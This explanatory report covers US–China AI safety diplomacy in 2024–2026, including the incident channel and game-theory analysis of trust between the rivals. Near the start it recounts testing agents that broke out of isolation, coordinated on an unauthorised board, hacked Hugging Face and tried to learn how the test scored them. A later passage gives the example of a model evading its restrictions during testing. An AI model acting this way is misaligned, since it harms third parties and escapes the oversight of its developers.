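# Trust and Rivalry in US–China Talks on AI Safety During a Trade War

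## What are the United States and China negotiating about AI?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments have discussed its dangers, with long gaps, since 2024. The current talks date from September 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold an "AI Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for either government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the talks, and they also lead their countries' negotiations over tariffs.

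The talks are about AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from advanced AI, whether through accidents, loss of human control or misuse. Most of the worry concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the same model can draft a letter, write software, look for weaknesses in a computer network or answer questions about chemistry, a government cannot prevent the dangerous uses by regulating one industry.

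### Why rivals would talk about this at all

The United States and China are talking about AI because some of its harms would cross borders. Many other harms are domestic matters. If a company's software rejects qualified job applicants, for example, that country's courts and regulators can handle it without involving a foreign government.

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer, often for hours and with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation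 that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

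The victim in that sequence could have been anywhere. If the agents had targeted a hospital network in Guangzhou, Chinese investigators would have seen an intrusion coming from American machines. For a week, nobody in the United States could have explained it, because the developer did not yet know. A Chinese official could reasonably have concluded that an American intelligence agency was responsible. This is the basic case for an incident channel, and it holds even if the two governments dislike each other.

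Misuse seems to be the worry the two governments share most readily. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes both as anxious about terrorists and criminal gangs getting hold of powerful systems. A gang has no reason to prefer its own country's models and will use whichever has the weakest safeguards, so each government has a stake in how carefully the other's companies work.

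Military accidents can happen without ill intent. If software misreads a radar track and a commander acts on the error, the other side's forces see a ship changing course or a missile battery going on alert without seeing the mistake that caused it.

### Geneva, May 2024

The first official round of talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two governments had agreed on it after a summit in San Francisco the year before, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by Chinese state television. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

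The American delegation wanted to discuss how each government manages the risks of advanced AI systems, and it complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

These restrictions are export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods or services abroad. The United States first imposed them on advanced chips bound for China in 2022, citing national security, and has widened them several times since (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). China has export controls too, chiefly on rare earths and other critical minerals that American manufacturers cannot easily buy elsewhere.

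No second round followed. Neither government has fully explained why in public, so any account is partly guesswork. Judging by what happened at Geneva, the most likely reason is that Chinese officials had little to gain from more talks if the Americans would not bargain over chips, and American officials did not want a meeting on safety to become a negotiation over export controls. Then the American election intervened. The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and held no AI talks with China until September 2026. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the September talks as the first such dialogue under Trump.

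Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping themselves produced the one result of this period when they met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The return of the talks in 2026

The United States and China had fought a tariff war and suspended it before AI returned to their agenda. Trump and Xi agreed to the truce in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. According to Sputnik's *Bessent Hails 'Constructive' Call With Chinese Vice Premier* (2025), the United States cut some of its tariffs, and China suspended its retaliatory rare earth controls and its port fees. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but the two governments have extended it to January 2027.

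Even this deal was described in different ways. Sputnik describes China as suspending its controls, while the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says China promised to "effectively eliminate" them. Similar discrepancies appear in the texts on AI.

In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the trip, dated 17 May, opens with an agreement to build a relationship of "strategic stability". The Chinese government confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI. The idea of an incident channel may also date from May. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that the two sides had agreed on it in principle that month.

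Reuters reported on 21 July that the talks would take place in September. The presidents had agreed to a dialogue two months earlier, so it seems to be a coincidence that the report came one day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to lead the agenda for the leaders' meeting. China had just signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai, and Asia Times found a good deal of suspicion in the Chinese press, with state media and commentators saying the Americans had asked for talks because they were afraid of falling behind.

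### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and He talked for about eight hours on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also attended, as did Li Chenggang, whom Beijing had just promoted to a senior post in trade negotiation, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. Technology policy specialists had led the American side in Geneva, but they did not lead it in New York.

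Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system of notification for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He also wanted a shared view of common goals and threats, and more openness between the two leading AI powers. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026) notes that China's official news agency, Xinhua, described the exchanges on economic and trade issues as candid and constructive but gave few details on AI.

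According to the same report, which cites Reuters, the negotiators did not discuss American export controls on advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. This is surprising because Chinese officials had pressed that grievance at Geneva. They may have decided that talks on AI risk were worth having without it, or they may have been saving it for the presidents or another negotiation, but the public record does not show which.

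Trump received Xi at the White House four days later. According to the Chinese account relayed in Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能* (2026), Xi said the two countries compete in AI but have more reason to cooperate, and that each should develop its own strengths rather than put up defences against the other. He asked for joint efforts against misuse and for continued human control of the technology. Trump replied that AI affects the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking.

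According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the three-day summit produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts still thought it was useful because it created working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. The AI agreements were part of a package that also included a Board of Trade for selected commercial issues and faster work on military crisis communications.

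### Two texts and two names

The White House published a fact sheet on the summit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government issued its own statement the next day. The two documents are very similar on AI, with a few differences.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
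| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning line | Bilateral channel for SI incidents | Communication channel for AI incidents |
| Meaning of "incident" | No definition | No definition |

The last row is the most important. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at once that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what one government would tell the other. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified, and the two texts do not settle the question. It was a large, unauthorised attack by frontier systems, but the victim was a private company and the American government was not involved. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,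 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Rudd told Chinese state television in early October that, as he understood it, the channel was already running. That seems inconsistent with Bessent's description of it on 10 November as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A telephone number may well exist, but no evidence has appeared of an agreed procedure for using it.

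It is also unclear whether the dialogue has begun. Both texts refer to the *next* exchange, which implies that the New York meeting was the first. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, did not correct the question or give a date, but suggested asking the Chinese department responsible.

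The names differ almost entirely because of American domestic politics. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because, he says, it means fake, and on 29 September he signed an order requiring the US government to say "super intelligence" instead. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had told reporters that the new mechanism was "going to be called the US-China AI dialogue". The American documents use SI simply as the new name for AI, whereas in the research literature "superintelligence" normally means a system far more capable than any human being.

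According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government did not quite confirm this. Asked about it on 26 September, the foreign ministry said that China takes the American position seriously and respects the American wording, and that the parties could keep exchanging views as the technology develops. Yicai's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) carries the full reply. The Chinese statement kept the ordinary Chinese term for AI. The simplest reading is that Trump raised the matter, Xi saw no reason to object, and the White House recorded his politeness as agreement. The name doesn't affect the substance of the talks, but the differing accounts are a small warning against relying on one government's version of what both have promised.

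Beyond the wording, the two governments disagree more seriously about where the talks should lead. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that a foreign journalist suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that the new arrangement looked like the American approach, limited to safety and alerts, and asked whether China was giving up its broader programme of international rules. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that China still wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and is also willing to keep talking with the United States. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, took nearly the opposite position. He wrote in a post that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The two governments could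 still warn each other about accidents, but their disagreement makes the AI Dialogue unlikely to grow by itself into anything resembling a treaty.

### Shenzhen, and a meeting that left no trace

Bessent gave the fullest public account of American aims on 10 November, in a speech in New York reported by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging testing practices goes beyond warning the other side after something has gone wrong, and neither of the September texts mentions it.

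Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the time of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent announced on CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account referred more generally to preventing security risks and keeping the technology under human control, and it named no military limits, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observes. In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, citing Reuters, reports that Bessent defended this in the same interview, arguing that an American technological lead is the best protection against dangerous Chinese models.

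One Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said that the two sides had confirmed their AI exchange for November 27 and were preparing the agenda and list of participants within their trade consultations. No public record shows that the meeting took place. There is no statement from either government, no list of participants and no agreed text.

The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. They may also have decided that Shenzhen was enough, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting there would advance the dialogue. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, slightly weakens that last explanation because it repeats that the next dialogue is set for November and mentions no session already held. The one deadline that both governments put in writing has passed, and outsiders cannot tell whether they met it.

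Relations in early December 2026 are calm by recent standards, except over chips. Officials from the two countries held military talks in Washington at the start of November on crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month on unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States seeks "strategic stability" and is not trying to strangle China. On 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry accused countries that abuse export controls of building a "technological iron curtain". The newest American restrictions have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models. Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can be used for hacking and were trained on sensitive data.

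Trump expects Xi at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. By then the AI Dialogue will be almost three months old. Its public record so far is one day of talks in New York, two parallel announcements and a warning line with no published rules.

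## When does it make sense to trust a rival?

The AI Dialogue can achieve something only if each government relies on the other to some degree. American officials will have to believe that a Chinese alert is genuine, or that Chinese laboratories ran the tests they reported, and Chinese officials will have to believe the same about American alerts and American companies' tests. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, offers a way to work out how much reliance is sensible. It can be applied even if the two sides dislike each other, but it requires an account of what each side wants, and most of the disagreement is about that.

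### Three kinds of rivalry

Suppose two states can each either show restraint or race. A state that shows restraint holds back its most powerful models until it has tested them properly. A state that races develops them as fast as it can and cuts back on safety work.

In a zero-sum game, such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. If AI were like this, any agreement that helped the United States would hurt China by the same amount, so one of the two governments would always be right to refuse it, however much it trusted the other.

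In a prisoner's dilemma, both states would be better off if they both held back than if they both raced, so they have a reason to make an agreement. But each does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes racing the "dominant" choice. A government would therefore break the agreement even if it were certain that its rival would keep it. To hold, an agreement needs penalties for cheating, or at least the prospect that cheating now will leave the cheater worse off later.

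In an assurance game, or stag hunt, a state that expects its rival to show restraint does best by showing restraint too. The second name comes from a story in Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will leave to chase a hare. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing course alone. The only reason to break an agreement on restraint in this game is fear that the rival will break it, so the two governments need reassurance most.

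Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how the benefit of winning compares with the danger of racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces this to one inequality. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The state that develops it first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one state accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm c. Before subtracting that harm, accelerating alone raises a state's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in an assurance game. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, for example, the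 gain is 1.2. Leaders who put the harm at 1 will race, and leaders who put it at 2 have a reason to hold back as long as the other side does.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is an assurance game. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing assume, a rival might attack before the project was finished, and losing control of such a system would threaten the state that built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also classify the race as an assurance game. The argument is a good reply to someone who expects AI to be decisive, but a much weaker one to someone who expects a useful but gradual lead with moderate risks. Katzke and Futerman accept that their argument doesn't cover gradual progress. Many officials who want to stay ahead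 of China probably hold the gradual view.

### How much trust is enough?

The payoffs below make an assurance game. The numbers are only illustrative, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let t be the chance, as the American government sees it, that China is trustworthy and will restrain as promised. Restraint gives the United States 4 if China is trustworthy and 0 if it isn't, so on average it is worth 4t. Racing gives 3 or 2, so on average it is worth 3t + 2(1 − t). Restraint is the better choice if

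4t > 3t + 2(1 − t), which simplifies to t > 2/3.

The United States should therefore restrain itself only if it thinks the odds that China is honest are better than two to one. This standard is demanding, even though both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. Compared with racing, restraint gains 1 if China is honest and loses 2 if it cheats. The threshold probability is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or two-thirds.

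The Chinese government has to make the same calculation about the Americans, and it also has to guess what the Americans think of China. A Chinese leader who would gladly hold back may still race because he expects the Americans to distrust him.

Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, lowers the threshold. Suppose that the United States catches Chinese cheating in time with probability d, and can then start racing itself and get 2 instead of 0. Restraint is now worth 4t + 2d(1 − t), and it beats racing if

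t > (2 − 2d)/(3 − 2d).

With an even chance of catching a cheat (d = 0.5), t has to exceed only 1/2. At d = 0.8 the threshold falls to about 0.29, so the United States could sensibly make an agreement even if it thought the other government would probably break it. Detection has to come in time, because the payoff is still 0 if the evidence of cheating arrives after the rival has pulled ahead.

The formula also sets the threshold slightly too high because it leaves out the possibility that China would catch American cheating, which would make racing less attractive to the United States. If both sides detect cheating equally well and a side caught cheating gets a payoff of 2, the threshold at d = 0.8 falls to about 0.18.

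Checking can even change which game the states are playing. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 5 instead of 3, the table would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no value of t would make restraint worthwhile. But if a cheat who is caught gets only 2, cheating an honest partner is worth 5 − 3d on average. This is less than 4 once d exceeds one third, so restraint becomes the best reply to restraint. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns 2018) describes such changes in the ranking of outcomes as a way to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

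All of this depends heavily on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. If the lone racer gets 2 and the lone restrainer 0, as their reasoning requires, t has to exceed only 1/9 even without any checking. That explains why they are confident that verification could be "far from perfect". Restraint is harder to justify in another of their examples, where the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese possession as bad as losing control, it will build unless an agreement brings the 20% below 10%.

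Naive trust means relying on a rival's promise without evidence of the rival's motives, a way to check compliance, or a fallback if the rival breaks the promise. In the terms used here, the government has no good estimate of t, d is zero, and the payoff for being cheated stays at 0. A government can improve any of these without liking its rival more.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

In the calculations so far, each state has cared only about its own payoff. States that fear each other may also care about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. If both states value nothing except the difference, the table becomes:

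| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 0, 0 | −3, +3 |
| **United States races** | +3, −3 | 0, 0 |

Racing is now the dominant choice. It gives the United States +3 instead of 0 if China restrains, and 0 instead of −3 if China races. Mutual restraint is worth no more than mutual racing, so neither government would gain from an agreement to restrain. The assurance game has become a zero-sum game because the two governments have changed what they count as a gain, even though the technology and its dangers have not changed.

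Most governments are somewhere in between. Suppose a state subtracts a fraction k of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is worth 4 − 4k, while racing against a restrained rival is still worth 3, since the rival gets 0. If k is below 1/4, restraint remains the best reply to restraint, but it requires more trust. At k = 0.1, the threshold without checking rises from 0.67 to 0.78. If k is between 1/4 and 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

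Political scientists debated how much states care about relative gains in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco defended the realist view that, with no world government to protect them, states fear not only cheating but also that a partner who keeps the bargain will gain more from it and later use the advantage against them. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Snidal agreed that this concern obstructs cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters much less if the underlying game isn't already a prisoner's dilemma, and less again as the number of states grows. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions sidestepped the realist argument, and Snidal offered a further proof of his result about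 the number of states. That result offers little reassurance about AI, where two states are far ahead of the others. His point about the underlying game is more useful, and the calculation with k illustrates it, since a mild concern for relative gains leaves the assurance game intact.

A state may care whether its rival gains more because the rival could later use that advantage against it. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, assumed that states want only to do well for themselves and looked at what they could do with an advantage. If war would do a state little enough damage to be a real option, falling behind today may hurt it tomorrow, and cooperation collapses. Cooperation becomes possible again when war would be too damaging to consider. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains that a state can spend the wealth it gains from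 trade on schools or on weapons.

For AI, then, much depends on whether a lead can be turned into military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects states with superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over those without it. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a country that might destroy some of its cities in return. Better missile defences would not remove the danger, because a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first is unlikely to bring a military advantage large enough to justify a panicked race.

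Fearon's argument is persuasive about invasion but less so about anything short of it. A state might use a lead in AI to spy, sabotage networks or dominate important industries without risking a nuclear reply. Fearon also accepts that AI could make nuclear forces look less secure and set off a costly effort to restore their security. Relative gains in AI are therefore a reasonable worry if they are large, last for some time and have military uses. Advanced chips plausibly meet that description. A warning that a model has escaped its test environment mostly doesn't, although a government might fear that the details would reveal what its models can do. Another chapter of the Perry World House volume compares AI security with nuclear security, where each country would, on the whole, rather the other's weapons were well guarded.

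### Cheap talk and costly signals

Since so much depends on t, an honest government has good reason to raise its rival's estimate of t. The easiest way is to promise good behaviour, but a government that planned to cheat would make the same promise. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk, because a government can make it just as easily whether or not it intends to keep it.

A costly signal is an action that would harm an insincere party too much for it to take, so it is evidence of sincerity. Suppose that American officials start with t = 0.5. If honest and dishonest governments are equally likely to issue a statement on AI safety, the statement leaves t at 0.5. Now suppose that an honest government would admit foreign inspectors to its largest data centres with probability 0.9, and a dishonest one with probability 0.3. If China admits the inspectors, t rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15)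 = 0.75, above the two-thirds threshold.

However, a signal's expense alone does not make it convincing. An honest state with the original payoffs gains 2 if its signal replaces mutual racing with mutual restraint. A cheat who would get 5 from racing against a restrained rival gains 3 from the same signal, so if signalling only requires spending money, the cheat will be willing to spend more. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that signalling can still work, but only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The most convincing signals therefore expose the sender to a danger that only a sincere state would accept, or deprive it of something that mainly a cheat would need. Kydd applied his theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that he would withdraw tank divisions from Eastern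 Europe. A leader planning to invade the West would have wanted to keep them.

The main objection comes from offensive realists, who believe that states have to assume the worst about each other because intentions can change and a sincere leader may have an insincere successor. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. This is some evidence that people draw the right sort of inference from a risky gesture, but little evidence about whether a government would dare to make one with its security at stake. Yoder and Haynes also note that there is little empirical work on how states reassure each other.

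The rule about cheap talk may have an exception. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* shows that a leader's plain statement can be credible if companies respond to it by making expensive changes because they expect cooperation. AI companies might do this by redesigning their products around a joint safety standard, but the announcements made so far seem unlikely to persuade them. Rules that a government, including China's, sets for its own companies may also be a signal, depending on how much they cost and whether officials enforce them.

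### Osgood's small steps

In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more cautious method called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One state begins by taking a conciliatory step without negotiating it first. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, the step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the first state, but clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival responds in kind, the first state takes a larger step. If not, it can reverse the first one. President John F. Kennedy did something similar when he halted nuclear tests. The Soviet Union reciprocated, and the exchange led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

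GRIT seems to conflict with Kydd's argument. A step small enough to be safe is also small enough for a dishonest government to copy, so such a government could match the first few moves and wait for a concession worth exploiting. It could also take each concession as a sign of weakness and give nothing back. GRIT can be defended on the grounds that its steps grow, so a dishonest government has to keep making real sacrifices to stay in the exchange. The other side learns a little from each step, before it has risked very much.

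Building trust through small gestures takes time, which may be a particular problem with AI. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma that goes on indefinitely, patient players can cooperate because each can punish cheating in later rounds. If they know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham and colleagues point out that developing AGI would end the game, although nobody knows in which round. In their model, states find it easier to cooperate if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within a year would have little reason to spend that year on small gestures.

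### What the models leave out

The table treats each state as a single actor, but the US Treasury Department leads the AI Dialogue while the Commerce Department decides on chip controls. A Chinese official could take the new controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting as evidence that the president's assurances were insincere, or only that the two departments have different jobs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists such internal contests among the factors missing from its model, and mentions that an American governing party also has to win the next election. Even a sincere American promise may last only until then. Outsiders find it harder to see disagreements inside the Chinese government, so they may see its actions as more unified than they are.

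The calculation also leaves out private companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. But a government can report only what its companies know, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI itself was slow to find out. So t has to cover ability as well as honesty, because a well-meaning government that knows little about its own laboratories is not a reliable partner.

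The two sides may also be unequal. Roussel and colleagues found conditions in which the leading state prefers to pause, while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. That outcome would not be stable with the payoffs in the first table, because a state that knew its rival was racing would do better to race too.

The most serious omission is probably uncertainty about the payoffs. Suppose a government decides that racing is more dangerous than it had thought, and lowers its payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 and for racing alone from 3 to 2. The trust it needs falls from two thirds to one third, although it has learned nothing new about its rival. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly suggests that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. The two governments may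 also disagree about the payoffs, or not know which payoffs the other is using. If Bessent's case for keeping an American lead means that he and his colleagues value racing alone above mutual restraint, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and proof of Chinese sincerity would not be enough to persuade them to hold back.

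## What has China offered on AI safety, and does its conduct match?

China has made many proposals on AI safety, but Beijing gave up little by making most of them. The Chinese government's demands on its own companies are better evidence of whether American officials can rely on China, because safety rules can delay products and reduce sales. The proposals are still worth reading closely because they show what China wants from other countries in return.

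### What China has proposed since 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls on governments to keep AI under human control and to test systems according to the risks they pose. It also claims that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain, which is plainly a reference to American export controls. China's first major offer already combined a safety principle that almost anyone could accept with a trade demand that Washington had rejected.

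In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, collected this and similar statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), choosing them because they were encouraging. The statements are good evidence of what Chinese leaders have been willing to say in public, but not of how those leaders weigh safety against growth.

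In July 2025, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang opened. Xi promoted the organization again that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, but *AI Safety in China #23* described its timetable as unclear. The newsletter is published by Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety and follows Chinese policy closely. According to the newsletter, Xi also raised AI with Trump at their meeting in South Korea, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing it.

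The organisation's present status is hard to establish. *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, from late September 2026, lists it among the things China had called for, along with a fund to help developing countries build AI capacity. The article's author, Li Yan, heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The list does not show whether the organisation has begun work.

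Xi himself has spoken about AI safety several times in 2026. At the Shanghai conference in July, he addressed the danger of losing control of AI. At the White House on 24 September, he said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "develop and manage" AI well, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*. Caixin reported his message to Trump in Shenzhen in November that AI must stay under human control. A Chinese state media account quoted by Lianhe Zaobao emphasized the word "manage", because official accounts of the two presidents' other areas of cooperation usually mention only closer cooperation or dialogue. The wording is a small but real change of emphasis.

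Li Yan gives the clearest list of what China would like from the United States, including notification of serious incidents, limits on dangerous behaviour by AI systems, research exchanges and common standards. In an essay published before the summit, *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li also suggested that the two governments rehearse extreme scenarios together. But Li writes that responsible countries can't use core technology as a bargaining chip or stretch national security to block supply chains, and that future cooperation depends partly on Washington giving up zero-sum thinking. China's own obligations under these proposals are much vaguer.

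### Liu Chong's "common language"

Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR, published a more specific proposal just after the September summit. Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026) describes it in detail in Korean, drawing on a South China Morning Post report of 30 September. Liu argues that the AI Dialogue should begin with a shared understanding of new risks and build trust gradually. He doesn't ask the two countries to adopt the same industrial policy or to share core technology or model parameters.

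He wants governments, companies and researchers to agree on shared definitions. He asks how much independent action by an AI system amounts to dangerous autonomy, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. The incident channel can't work well until someone settles what counts as an incident.

This kind of work has a precedent. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on terminology, according to the Tsinghua centre's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that such research cooperation intensified while cooperation between the governments broke down. Experts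 can evidently agree on definitions in a bad political climate, but it is less clear that their definitions change what officials do. The two governments had years of such work to draw on and still left "incident" undefined.

Liu's second idea is a system in which the response rises or falls with the risk. A fixed red line would forbid something outright, such as any AI system that can decide by itself to use a nuclear weapon, but Liu thinks AI is changing too fast for abstract lines to separate safe from unsafe. For example, if a model tried to evade its restrictions during a laboratory test, the developer might only have to watch it more closely. If the model reached an outside network, the developer might have to tell its government, which would warn the other government. If the behaviour continued after repairs, training might have to stop.

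A scale like this is easier to revise than a treaty prohibition, and it can address worrying behaviour before a disaster. Its disadvantage is that each government would judge where its own companies fall on the scale. A red line can also be crossed secretly, but once the facts are known there is less to argue about. A graded system therefore needs more verification than Liu's proposal describes, or at least a procedure for settling disagreements about severity.

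Other Chinese specialists do want red lines, including Li Yan at Liu's institution. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University would explicitly forbid AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He also wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" in the same way, so that they don't use the term for very different levels of machine autonomy. The two approaches are compatible if governments prohibit a few military uses outright and grade everything else.

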